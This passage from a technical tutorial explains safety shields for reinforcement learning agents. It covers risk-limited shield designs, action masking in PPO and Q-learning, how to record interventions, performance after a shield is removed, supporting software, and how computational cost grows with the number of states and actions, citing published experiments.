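The proof uses an example in which the agent is sent left or right with equal probability. On each side, it can choose a safe action or an unsafe one that is certain to cause a violation. If the probability of a violation is limited to 50%, the agent may choose the unsafe action on one side but not on both.

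Suppose the agent goes left and chooses the harmful action. Whether its policy meets the limit depends on what it would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield permits the harmful action on both sides, an agent that always chooses it will certainly cause a violation. If the shield blocks it on the left, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit by avoiding the harmful action on the right.

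A risk budget avoids this problem because the agent must divide it between left and right before the toss. The shield then has access to the amount of risk the agent reserved for the side it did not visit.

Without a budget, the shield has to make an assumption about that other side. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk along the path the agent has actually taken. For an agent that does not randomise, this is

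Σ Pr(path to sₖ) · [risk(sₖ, aₖ) − m(sₖ)],

where sₖ and aₖ are the state and action at step k. The shield blocks an action if this sum would exceed the limit minus m(s₀), the lowest achievable risk from the start.

This works well in the four-step task, where the first B adds 10% and the shield blocks the second because it would add another 9%. But in the coin-toss example, the harmful action adds only 50% on either side, so the shield permits it on both. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

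The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the most harmful actions everywhere else. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments the shield was no more permissive than a worst-case shield.

The most useful designs fall between these two. They start with only the safest actions and add choices from the agent's past behaviour one at a time. Before adding each choice, an algorithm calculates the highest risk of any policy the shield would then permit, and rejects the choice if that risk exceeds the limit. In the coin-toss example, the resulting shield might permit the harmful action on the left but never on the right.

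A designer can build such a shield offline from logs, or online while the agent runs. The online version must wait until an episode ends before permitting anything new. If it updated during the episode, it could permit the harmful action on whichever side the coin flip had determined, and the total risk would again be 100%.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a power-management problem and three grid tasks. The table gives some of their results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry shows the probability of a violation, then the share of actions the shield allowed.

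| Task and limit | No shield | Worst-case shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Small drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The additive δ-shield had no effect in the first two tasks, even though the agents were well over the limit. On the large drone grid, it stayed within the limit, though its design does not guarantee this, and it allowed more than the new shields. The online and offline shields met the limit in all three tasks and, on the drone grids, allowed far more than the worst-case shield.

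The online and offline shields need more computation than the worst-case shield, but not a prohibitive amount. The online shield handled at least 700 checks per second, compared with at least 2,200 for the worst-case shield, and used less than 500 MB of extra memory. The largest model had 87,000 states. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

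### Choosing the limit and the horizon

Allowing a small risk can greatly improve what an agent learns. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package while the wind in each cell has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. They trained the drone without a shield and with shields that limited the risk of hitting a building over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%.

The unshielded drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. The drones with limits of 3% and 5% still flew through the gap but kept slightly further from the buildings. The drone with a limit of 0 took a long detour around them and earned a lower final reward. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training, as expected. But the drones with limits of 3% and 5% also learned faster and earned more than either the unshielded drone or the one with a limit of 0. These shields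 checked each step separately, so the limits do not cap the probability of a crash over a whole delivery.

To choose a limit, the designer first calculates m for the starting state. This is the lowest risk any policy can achieve, so a lower limit is impossible to meet. If the limit must cover the whole task, the designer can use a risk budget or one of Heck and colleagues' safe shields.

If a task lasts n steps and the total risk limit is p, a simpler option is to calculate all risks up to the end of the task and permit only actions whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by at most (p − m(s₀))/n. Each step then adds at most this amount to the total risk, so the total cannot exceed p. However, the agent cannot save up its allowance for a risk worth taking. In the four-step task, it gets 2.5% per step, so it can never take B.

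The horizon must not be too long. If every policy has at least a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, the risk is at least about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000, and a violation is certain over an unlimited run. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in the model accumulate over longer horizons.

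A check with too short a horizon misses danger, as the one-step check did with the car approaching the wall. Jansen and colleagues had a similar problem in Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent never won. Ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, although the shield still improved the average score.

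Jansen and colleagues also suggest temporarily loosening a δ-shield when the agent stops making progress. This can free a stuck agent, but it permits riskier actions until the shield returns to the designer's original setting.

### When every action is too risky

A shield with a risk limit permits actions that sometimes turn out badly, so even when the model is right, the agent can reach a state where every action exceeds the limit. The agent therefore needs the fallback more often than it would with a worst-case shield.

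For example, if the car is three cells from the wall at speed 3 and the risk limit is 1%, Pranger and Könighofer's least-risk rule makes it brake, which gives it a 97% chance of stopping in time.

This rule is less helpful when a violation is certain. At two cells and speed 3, every action has a risk of 100%, so the shield permits all of them, including driving into the wall at full speed. The calculation covers only the probability of a crash, not its severity. A designer can fix this by breaking ties with a second criterion, such as the lowest expected speed at impact.

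## Training an agent that sees only the permitted actions

Whether it allows no risk or a little, a pre-shield outputs a list of the actions permitted in the current state. The learning algorithm should use this list both to choose an action and to learn from the result. If it uses the list only to choose, the agent still takes only permitted actions, but it learns from the wrong probabilities or values.

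### Masking in policy-gradient algorithms

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO adjust the agent's probabilities directly. A neural network gives each action a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)),

where l(a) is the score of action a and the sum runs over all actions b. If the agent takes action a and then receives a return of G, the algorithm changes the network in the direction of G · ∇ log π(a | s). This gradient is G · (1 − π(a | s)) for the score of the chosen action and −G · π(b | s) for the score of every other action b.

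To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a score of 1. The table applies the paper's numbers to the delivery drone. The shield forbids south, and the drone flies north and receives a return of 1.

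| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score after masking | 1 | 1 | −10⁸ | 1 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that training with the mask still produces a correct policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the standard policy gradient theorem requires. The update therefore follows the gradient of the masked policy's expected return.

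The proof assumes that the algorithm uses the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to calculate the update. Huang and Ontañón tried a naive version that chose actions with the mask but calculated the gradient without it. It did well on small problems, but its policy changed much more from one update to the next, and on the largest problem it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates, so the program has to store the mask for every step along with the state, action and reward.

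### Masking in Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With a mask, one step of the algorithm looks like this:

```
with probability ε:
    a ← random action from permitted(s)
otherwise:
    a ← action in permitted(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

take action a, observe reward r and next state s′

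if s′ ends the episode:
    target ← r
else:
    target ← r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) among actions a′ in permitted(s′)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (target − Q(s, a))
```

Here α is the learning rate. The target must include only permitted actions, because otherwise the agent may value a state for an action it can never take there.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) illustrates the problem with a small example. One route leads to a junction, where the agent can pass through an unsafe state to earn 3 or take a safe branch to earn 1. Another route is safe throughout and earns 2. An agent trained without the constraint learns to take the first route to earn 3. If the designer masks unsafe actions only after training, the agent still goes to the junction, where it can now earn only 1. With a masked target, the agent learns that the junction is worth only 1 and takes the route that earns 2.

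Masking the agent's choices throughout training does not solve this problem if the target remains unmasked. The agent never tries the forbidden actions, so experience never corrects their estimated values. Suppose every step gives a reward of -1 and all estimates start at 0. The estimates for permitted actions fall below 0 as the agent learns, but those for forbidden actions stay at 0. The unmasked maximum is therefore 0 in any state with a forbidden action, and the agent learns as if the rest of the journey from that state carried no penalty.

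In a deep Q-network, which estimates Q with a neural network, a program can apply the mask by setting the outputs for forbidden actions below those for all permitted ones. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) uses this method for an agent that removes pieces from a board and must not select a piece that isn't there. Deep Q-networks learn from stored experience, so each record also needs the mask for the next state.

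### What to record when a post-shield changes an action

Suppose the car approaching the wall is at a distance of 4 and a speed of 2. The agent proposes accelerating, but a post-shield makes the car brake. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step:

| Recorded action and reward | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Accelerating, with the reward for braking | The agent learns that proposing to accelerate is as good as braking |
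| Accelerating, with the reward for braking minus a penalty | The agent learns to avoid the proposal, but the penalty changes the task's rewards |
| Braking, with its own reward | The agent learns the true result of braking but nothing about its own proposal |
| Both braking with its own reward and accelerating with a penalty | The agent learns about both actions, but one record contains an action it did not choose |

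Whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one the shield substituted depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions come from the agent's current policy, so recording the proposed action suits them better. The shield is then treated as part of the environment. If the agent proposes accelerating and the shield brakes instead, braking counts as the effect of the agent's choice to accelerate.

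Recording the executed action can bias the updates of an on-policy algorithm. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating 90% of the time, braking 5% and holding speed 5%. If the shield replaces every accelerate action with braking, 95% of the records show braking. If all returns are positive, the updates make braking more likely even when holding speed would earn just as much. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can use these records without this problem because they can learn from actions that another policy chose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the executed action, but Krasowski and colleagues consider this better suited to off-policy learning.

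Penalties improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' tests on continuous control tasks, but in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, every penalized agent settled on a suboptimal route. A penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid places where the shield might intervene, even if the best safe route passes through them. It also does not guarantee that the final policy will stop proposing unsafe actions.

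Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent propose a ranked list of actions instead of one. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses another only if all of them are unsafe. The agent can then learn about several actions from one step. With a list of three, a single step can provide up to four updates.

### When convergence proofs still apply

Some learning algorithms, such as tabular Q-learning, are proven to eventually find the best policy for any finite MDP, given enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. A pre-shield removes the forbidden actions from the original MDP, while a post-shield gives each unsafe action the effects of its replacement. The algorithm finds the best policy for this combined MDP. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*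 (2020) makes the same point about Q-learning with a masked target.

The argument has two conditions. First, the agent must observe everything that determines the shield's decisions. In the water tank, for example, it must observe both the water level and how long the valve has kept its setting.

Second, the shield must not change during training. A post-shield may choose replacements at random, but the probabilities for a given state and proposed action must stay the same. If the shield changes, the same proposal in the same state can have different results than before, so the agent's earlier experience no longer matches the problem it is learning to solve. The agent may also have almost stopped exploring by the time a relaxed shield permits a useful action.

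This affects several of the shields described earlier, including δ-shields that loosen when the agent is stuck, online shields that add permitted actions between episodes, and shields that repair their own rules. Once such a shield stops changing, the convergence argument applies again, as long as the agent still explores and learns enough to replace its old estimates. Deep neural networks usually have no general convergence proof, with or without a shield.

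### Masks compared with penalties

Huang and Ontañón tested how well masks and penalties work as the number of invalid actions grows. They trained PPO agents to collect resources in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, on maps of four sizes. An invalid action, such as giving an order to an empty square, wastes a turn but does no harm. The agent usually had two units to command, so a randomly chosen square was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest.

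Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Others had a mask that let them select and target only valid units. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs.

| Map | Highest average return with any penalty | Average return with a mask | Share of training before masked agents solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 8.7% |
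| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 11.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 11.5% |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 18.4% |

Penalizing invalid actions worked only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was not too large. Agents trained with a penalty of 1 learned to avoid invalid actions but earned almost nothing on any map, apparently because the penalty discouraged exploration. On the 10 × 10 map, agents trained with a mask found their first reward after 0.05% of training, while those trained with penalties took between 1.6% and 3.4%.

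The experiment shows how much a mask can reduce exploration, but most safety problems are less extreme because a shield usually forbids only a small share of actions. In the braking example, the shield blocked 18 of 120 state-action pairs.

### How unmasked training suppresses useful actions

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, March 2026) identifies another reason why agents do worse without a mask. In its example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so each update makes the agent less likely to choose it. The network uses many of the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so these updates also make "descend" less likely at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. By the time the agent gets there, it almost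 never tries "descend".

Their theorem gives an upper limit on this probability. Suppose there are n actions, all equally likely at first, and action a is valid in a state s* that the agent has not visited. After T updates,

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where K is the total suppression over those updates. Each update adds more to K if the learning rate is high, if it pushes the action down strongly in the visited states, or if the network represents those states in a similar way to s*. The theorem assumes that the action is always worse than some valid action in the visited states, that the network's representation of states is fixed, and that it is similar enough for the suppression to carry over.

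A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. This keeps the probability above zero but does not eliminate the suppression, and a larger bonus makes learning less efficient. With a mask, the gradient for "descend" in the corridor is zero, as it is for south in the drone example, so these updates do not suppress it.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a survival and dungeon game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing "descend" at staircases fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%. In a corridor task from MiniHack, another dungeon game, the unmasked agent's probability of opening a door when it could fell from 9% to below 0.1%.

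The effect on final performance was smaller. In Craftax, unmasked agents with three different network designs ended with average returns of 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9, compared with 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 for masked agents. Masking made little difference in a simpler version of the game. In these tests, most unmasked agents eventually recovered, but only after spending much of their training on the problem.

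The finding matters for safety when an action is dangerous in most states but necessary in a few. An agent that learns from penalties may avoid the action everywhere, while a state-dependent mask forbids it only where it is dangerous.

### Experiments with safety shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several tasks, with these main results:

| Task | Safety rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
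| Visiting regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order | Avoid walls and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | The shielded agent learned faster; an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the highest reward |
| Visiting regions of a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Avoid walls and the opponent | Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route |
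| Driving a car around a block | Avoid walls | The shielded agent learned faster and never crashed; the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | The shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance |
| Controlling the water tank | Keep the level within its limits and each valve setting for three seconds | All agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner |

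The grid and tank agents used tables of values, while the car and submarine agents used deep Q-networks. The shields for the grids, car and tank each took two seconds or less to compute. In Seaquest, the submarine game, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator.

Könighofer and colleagues used a pre-shield and PPO with its default settings in their 2025 demonstration with a hostile second drone. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent learned to deliver packages in much less time than the unshielded agent, and it never violated the safety rule.

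In the MiniGridSafe experiments of June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer used a grid on which another character patrolled a fixed route. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 if the character caught it and lost 0.01 per step. The shield permitted no risk, even if the character moved in the worst possible way. The agent with the shield quickly learned to reach the goal, while the agent without one never learned to avoid the character reliably and its reward stayed low. On the slippery tiles beside lava, agents with shields also earned high rewards early in training. Both sets of results are averages over five runs.

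Part of the shielded agent's advantage in these experiments comes from the model that the shield uses. The shield already accounts for the other drone or character, so the agent can focus on learning to reach the goal. The comparison is fair for a designer who already has a model, but it does not include the work of building one.

### How a shield can slow learning

A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise to new situations. A restrictive shield may keep the agent out of those states, or out of the part of the environment where the best policy lies. If the mask leaves only one action, that action has a probability of 1 and its policy gradient is zero, so the agent learns nothing about how to choose in that state. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent can't learn properly if the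 check can verify only one or a few actions efficiently.

With a post-shield, the choice of fallback action matters too. If the shield always brakes, the agent sees the results of braking much more often than those of other safe actions. Choosing a safe action at random gives the agent more varied experience but also adds randomness when the agent is trying to use what it has learned. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a replacement close to the agent's original choice, or the next action on its ranked list.

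### Removing the shield after training

An agent that never violated a constraint during training may do so as soon as the designer removes the shield. Training does not directly update the score of a masked action, so the agent never learns to give that action a low probability. The score instead depends on the network's initial values and on what the network has learned in other states. A post-shield can cause a similar problem. If it replaces accelerating with braking and the agent receives the reward for braking, the agent has no reason to stop proposing to accelerate.

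When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in episodes of at most 200 steps. On the three larger maps, they still did much better than agents trained with penalties, so they had learned something useful about the task. But if the forbidden actions had been dangerous rather than just invalid, the agents would have caused many accidents.

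Zabounidis and colleagues found an even larger drop in Craftax, where the returns of agents trained with a mask fell from between 30 and 46 to −0.9 without the true mask. In the MiniHack task, returns fell from 0.9 or more to between 0.1 and 0.3. Training with a mask does little to make a network represent whether an action is valid in a given state.

To address this, they trained the network to predict the valid actions while it learned the task with the true mask. The training gave more weight to errors that would change the policy most. With their best network design, the agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate. That accuracy was enough for a game, but it can't guarantee safety, because a single error could permit a catastrophic action. An agent that needs a hard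 guarantee should therefore keep its shield after training.

### Software and its requirements

TempestPy, the Python library that Pranger and Könighofer introduced in 2026, computes shields and connects them to environments that use Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies four things:

- a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems
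- a safety property, such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which stands for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps
- a risk limit
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model

TempestPy calculates the risk of every state-action pair before training and stores the results. It can then provide a mask as a pre-shield or replace unsafe actions as a post-shield. For MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid environments, the software writes the PRISM model automatically and no translation function is needed. For other environments, building the model can take a lot of work. TempestPy also lists every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

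MaskablePPO, documented in Stable-Baselines3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, is one algorithm that accepts masks from a pre-shield. It supports discrete actions, including those made up of several discrete choices, but not continuous ones. It does not support recurrent policies, which carry information from earlier steps, so if the shield's rules depend on history, the designer should include the relevant history in the observation.

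The environment must provide a function that returns the current mask. During training, MaskablePPO retrieves the mask automatically, but afterwards the user must pass it in each time the agent chooses an action. If the user forgets, the agent chooses from all the actions. Evaluation also requires special versions of the usual functions. The standard tool for checking a custom environment, `check_env`, ignores masks and executes a random action, so it is unsafe to run on a physical machine that has no other protection.

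## How the cost of the check grows with states and actions

A shield needs computing time at two stages. Before training, an algorithm analyses the model to find the safe states or the risk of each action. Then, at every step, the shield produces a mask for the current state. A problem can be easy at one stage and impossible at the other, so a designer should estimate the computing time for both before building the shield.

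### Why the analysis is both linear and exponential

Published accounts of the first stage's cost seem to differ. Könighofer and colleagues say that the backward algorithm takes time linear in the size of the game graph, and that the risk calculation is linear too. But *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes the cost as exponential in the number of state variables, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) as exponential in the number of agents.

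Both descriptions are correct, because they measure the size of the problem differently. The graph has one node for each state, and the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. The car approaching the wall has 11 × 4 = 44 states. Adding brake temperature with ten levels would make 440, and adding tyre wear with ten levels would make 4,400. Each new variable adds a line or two to the designer's description of the model but makes both the graph and the running time ten times larger.

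The linear bound holds for the version of the algorithm with a queue, but rescanning every state in every round can take much longer.

A rule that depends on history multiplies the number of states again. The water tank has about 100 levels, and the automaton for its valve rule has six states, so the combined game has about 600. If the shield had to consider five such tanks together, their automata alone would multiply the number of states by 6⁵, or 7,776.

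Rules about rates of change have a similar effect. For a rule about the k-th difference, Cano and colleagues prove that their algorithm takes time of order |S|^(k+1) · |A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. On a grid of 41 × 41 positions, a limit on jerk (k = 3) involves about 8 trillion sequences of four positions.

Most of those sequences cannot occur, because a vehicle moves only a few cells at a time. If it can reach at most B positions in one step, an algorithm that skips impossible sequences needs time of order |S| · B^k · |A|. A vehicle that moves forward by up to five cells along each axis can reach 36 positions, so at most 78 million sequences remain.

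### From one car to twenty

The single braking car has 132 state-action pairs. Suppose five such cars share a road and must not hit each other. Whether one car can safely brake then depends on where the others are and how fast they are moving, so the shield has to analyse all five together:

- The joint state lists every car's distance and speed, so there are 44⁵ states, or about 165 million.
- A joint action chooses one of three actions for each car, so there are 3⁵ = 243 joint actions.
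- The number of state-action pairs is 132⁵, or about 40 billion.

On the slippery road, where a moving car may slide an extra cell, the analysis would have to consider up to 660 billion outcomes. If the cars could not affect each other, five separate analyses totaling 660 pairs would be enough.

With 20 cars, there are about 3.5 billion joint actions to check at each decision. Continuous actions cause the same problem when a designer divides them into levels. A robot arm with six joints and ten levels of force for each has a million possible actions, and with 20 levels it has 64 million.

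### What tables, loops and parallel hardware can handle

A designer can store the whole mask in a lookup table or check the actions one by one at each decision. The table below is based on three assumptions: the stored mask uses one bit per state-action pair, checking one action takes a microsecond, and the robot arm has a million states.

| Problem | Size of stored mask | Time to check all actions | Time with 1,000 processors |
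|---|---|---|---|
| 1 car | 17 bytes | 3 microseconds | Not needed |
| 5 cars | 5 GB | 0.24 milliseconds | Not needed |
| 10 cars | 200 million TB | 59 milliseconds | 0.06 milliseconds |
| 20 cars | About 3 × 10⁴¹ bytes | 58 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
| Robot arm, six joints | 125 GB | 1 second | 1 millisecond |

For five cars, either approach works. The mask fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but a loop needs much less space because it requires only the 21 MB set W of safe states. It checks whether each action's possible next states all belong to W. A shield with a risk limit needs more memory than the mask because it stores numbers instead of bits. At eight bytes per risk, the table for five cars would take 320 GB, but the designer can change the limit without repeating the analysis, as Jansen and colleagues do with their lookup table.

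For ten cars, checking the actions is still fast, but W alone would take 3.4 million GB. The loop is therefore useful only if the shield can recognise a safe state without storing W. A simple formula, d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2, identifies the safe states for a single car, but there may be no such formula for interacting cars.

The robot arm has the opposite problem. Its W takes up only 125 kB, but checking a million actions takes a second. This may be acceptable for a machine that makes one decision a minute. During training, though, the shield has to produce a mask at every step, so the checks alone would take almost six days over 500,000 steps. Parallel hardware helps because it can check different actions at the same time.

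But parallel hardware does not change the rate of growth. Each extra car multiplies the number of joint actions by 3 and the number of state-action pairs by 132. A computer a thousand times faster could handle six more cars at each decision but only one more in the analysis before training.

### What published shields have handled

Jansen and colleagues measured how long their Pac-Man shields took to compute on a single processor core. The program made many separate calls to a model checker, which calculated the risks.

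| Maze | Ghosts | Calls to the model checker | Total time | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes | 0.10 seconds |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes | 0.18 seconds |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour | 0.07 seconds |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 0.07 seconds |

The total time rose mainly because there were more calls. Each call took roughly the same time because Jansen and colleagues kept the individual models small. A complete model of the classic Pac-Man game has about 10⁵⁰ states because it records which dots Pac-Man has eaten. Leaving out the dots, which do not affect safety, reduced the model to about 10¹² states.

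Even that was too large to analyse at once. Instead, the program analysed only the next ten steps from one situation at a time and treated each ghost separately, so each model had only about a million states. This also kept memory use low and let the program divide the work among several cores.

In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues wrote that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. They cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which reports the same Pac-Man experiments. The claim could easily mislead a designer, because "billions" refers to the size of the environment, and the reductions above meant that no program analysed a model of that size all at once.

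Recent shields that analyse a whole model at once work with much smaller models. The largest models of Heck and colleagues and of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had around 100,000 states. As of June 2026, TempestPy still listed every state individually, but Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents whole sets of states with compact formulas.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, handled a larger number of states by dividing a continuous state space into a grid. In their main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The grid has 1,300 velocities, 550 heights and two modes (in the air or stopped), for a total of 1.43 million cells. The tool computed a shield in 218 seconds.

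The running time does not depend only on the number of cells, though. A shield for an electrical circuit that raises voltage had only 136,800 cells but took 1,430 seconds to compute. The circuit behaves much more randomly than the ball, so the tool ran 20 simulations from each sampled state instead of one.

Simulations can also miss rare outcomes, so this method lacks the absolute guarantee of a complete analysis. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields in 10,000 runs and found no violations.

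### Signs that a project has reached the limit

A designer can find out early whether the analysis will run out of memory by measuring how much it uses on small versions of the problem. Each extra car multiplies the number of state-action pairs by the same factor, so measurements for one, two and three cars give a good idea of how much memory five cars will need.

A better algorithm can sometimes save a lot of time and memory. On a 41 × 41 grid, a standard method took 40 seconds and used 2.4 GB of memory to compute a shield. Cano and colleagues' method, which stores one fewer position, computed the same shield in 2 seconds using 220 MB.

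The finished shield must also fit on the machine that will use it, and a table that fits on a workstation may be too large for a small robot's controller. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues merged neighbouring cells that had the same permitted actions, which reduced the 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions without changing the shield's decisions.

Small changes to a problem can make the analysis much slower. In one test by Cano and colleagues, a vehicle on a grid of about 540 × 120 positions had to obey limits on its speed, acceleration, jerk and rate of change of jerk. Their fastest method took 24 seconds. When they gave the vehicle a wider range of speed commands and slightly loosened three of the limits, the method failed to finish within 60 seconds. It could no longer rule out any candidate sequences before each of the later stages of the analysis, whereas with the tighter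 limits it had ruled out about 90% of them.

The acceptable time depends on how often the designer has to repeat the analysis. Six hours is reasonable for a maze that never changes, but too long for a warehouse whose shelves move every day.

In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) timed risk calculations made while an agent played a two-player version of the game Snake, with 200 calculations for each horizon. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. With horizons close to 30, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest took minutes.

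A designer should therefore compare the slowest calculation with the deadline. If the snake had to choose a direction every second, a shield with a horizon of 20 steps would sometimes be too late, even though it would be fast enough on average.

The time in these tests grew exponentially with the horizon. The risk calculation takes only linear time for a fixed set of states, but the program built a new model for each decision, and every extra step made more states reachable. A faster computer would therefore extend the horizon by only a few steps.

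Krasowski and colleagues note that when there is not enough time to find all the safe actions, the only practical replacement for an unsafe proposed action is a fallback action from a controller already known to be safe. A designer can record how often the shield uses the fallback because it ran out of time, since regular use means the agent is no longer choosing many of its own actions.

Larger cells save memory and time but leave fewer permitted actions, because a shield can permit an action in a cell only if the action is safe from every state in that cell. Brorholt and colleagues found that a coarser grid for the bouncing ball gave a more restrictive shield, or one with no safe actions at all.

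For example, suppose the designer groups the braking car's distances into three blocks (0–3, 4–7 and 8–10), which reduces the model from 44 states to 12. The table gives the smallest distance at which the shield permits each action, with the exact shield's figure in brackets.

| Current speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 4 (1) |
| 1 | 0 (0) | 4 (1) | 8 (3) |
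| 2 | 4 (1) | 8 (3) | Never (6) |
| 3 | 8 (3) | Never (6) | Never (6) |

The car can no longer accelerate to speed 3, even from ten cells away. Accelerating from speed 2 in the last block would leave it 5 to 7 cells away, in the middle block. The shield does not distinguish these distances from 4, where a car at speed 3 might brake to a distance of 2. That distance is in the first block, along with distance 0, where a car at speed 2 is certain to crash. The shield therefore treats the whole first block as dangerous at speed 2, and the middle block as dangerous at speed 3.

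The shield permits 63 of the original state-action pairs, compared with 102 for the exact shield. If all 11 distances were in a single block, a parked car could never move.

The coarse shield in this example is still safe, so a designer who only counts violations will not notice that it blocks safe actions. The designer can check for this by recomputing the shield with smaller cells, at least for part of the state space, and comparing the permitted actions. If the finer grid permits many more, the coarse grid was blocking safe actions. But the finer grid may take too much computation to use everywhere, since halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six.

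## Reducing the number of states that must be analysed

When there are only a few actions but too many states, a designer can still check every action but make the analysis smaller. Four common ways to do this are leaving out features that do not affect safety, analysing only the states the agent could soon reach, looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and grouping continuous states into cells.

### Leaving out features that do not affect safety

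A shield needs only the features that help to predict a violation. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination. The agent still sees these features, but the shield uses a smaller, safety-relevant model. A designer can find the features to keep in four steps:

1. List the variables that appear in the safety rule.
2. Add every variable that affects the next value of a variable on the list.
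3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing.
4. Build the model from the listed variables only.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. The safety rule limits the pole's angle. The angle changes with the pole's angular velocity, which depends on the angle and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or velocity. The shield therefore needs only two of the four variables, the pole's angle and angular velocity. With each variable divided into 30 intervals, the shield has 900 cells to analyse instead of 810,000. The agent still uses the cart's position because the reward depends on it.

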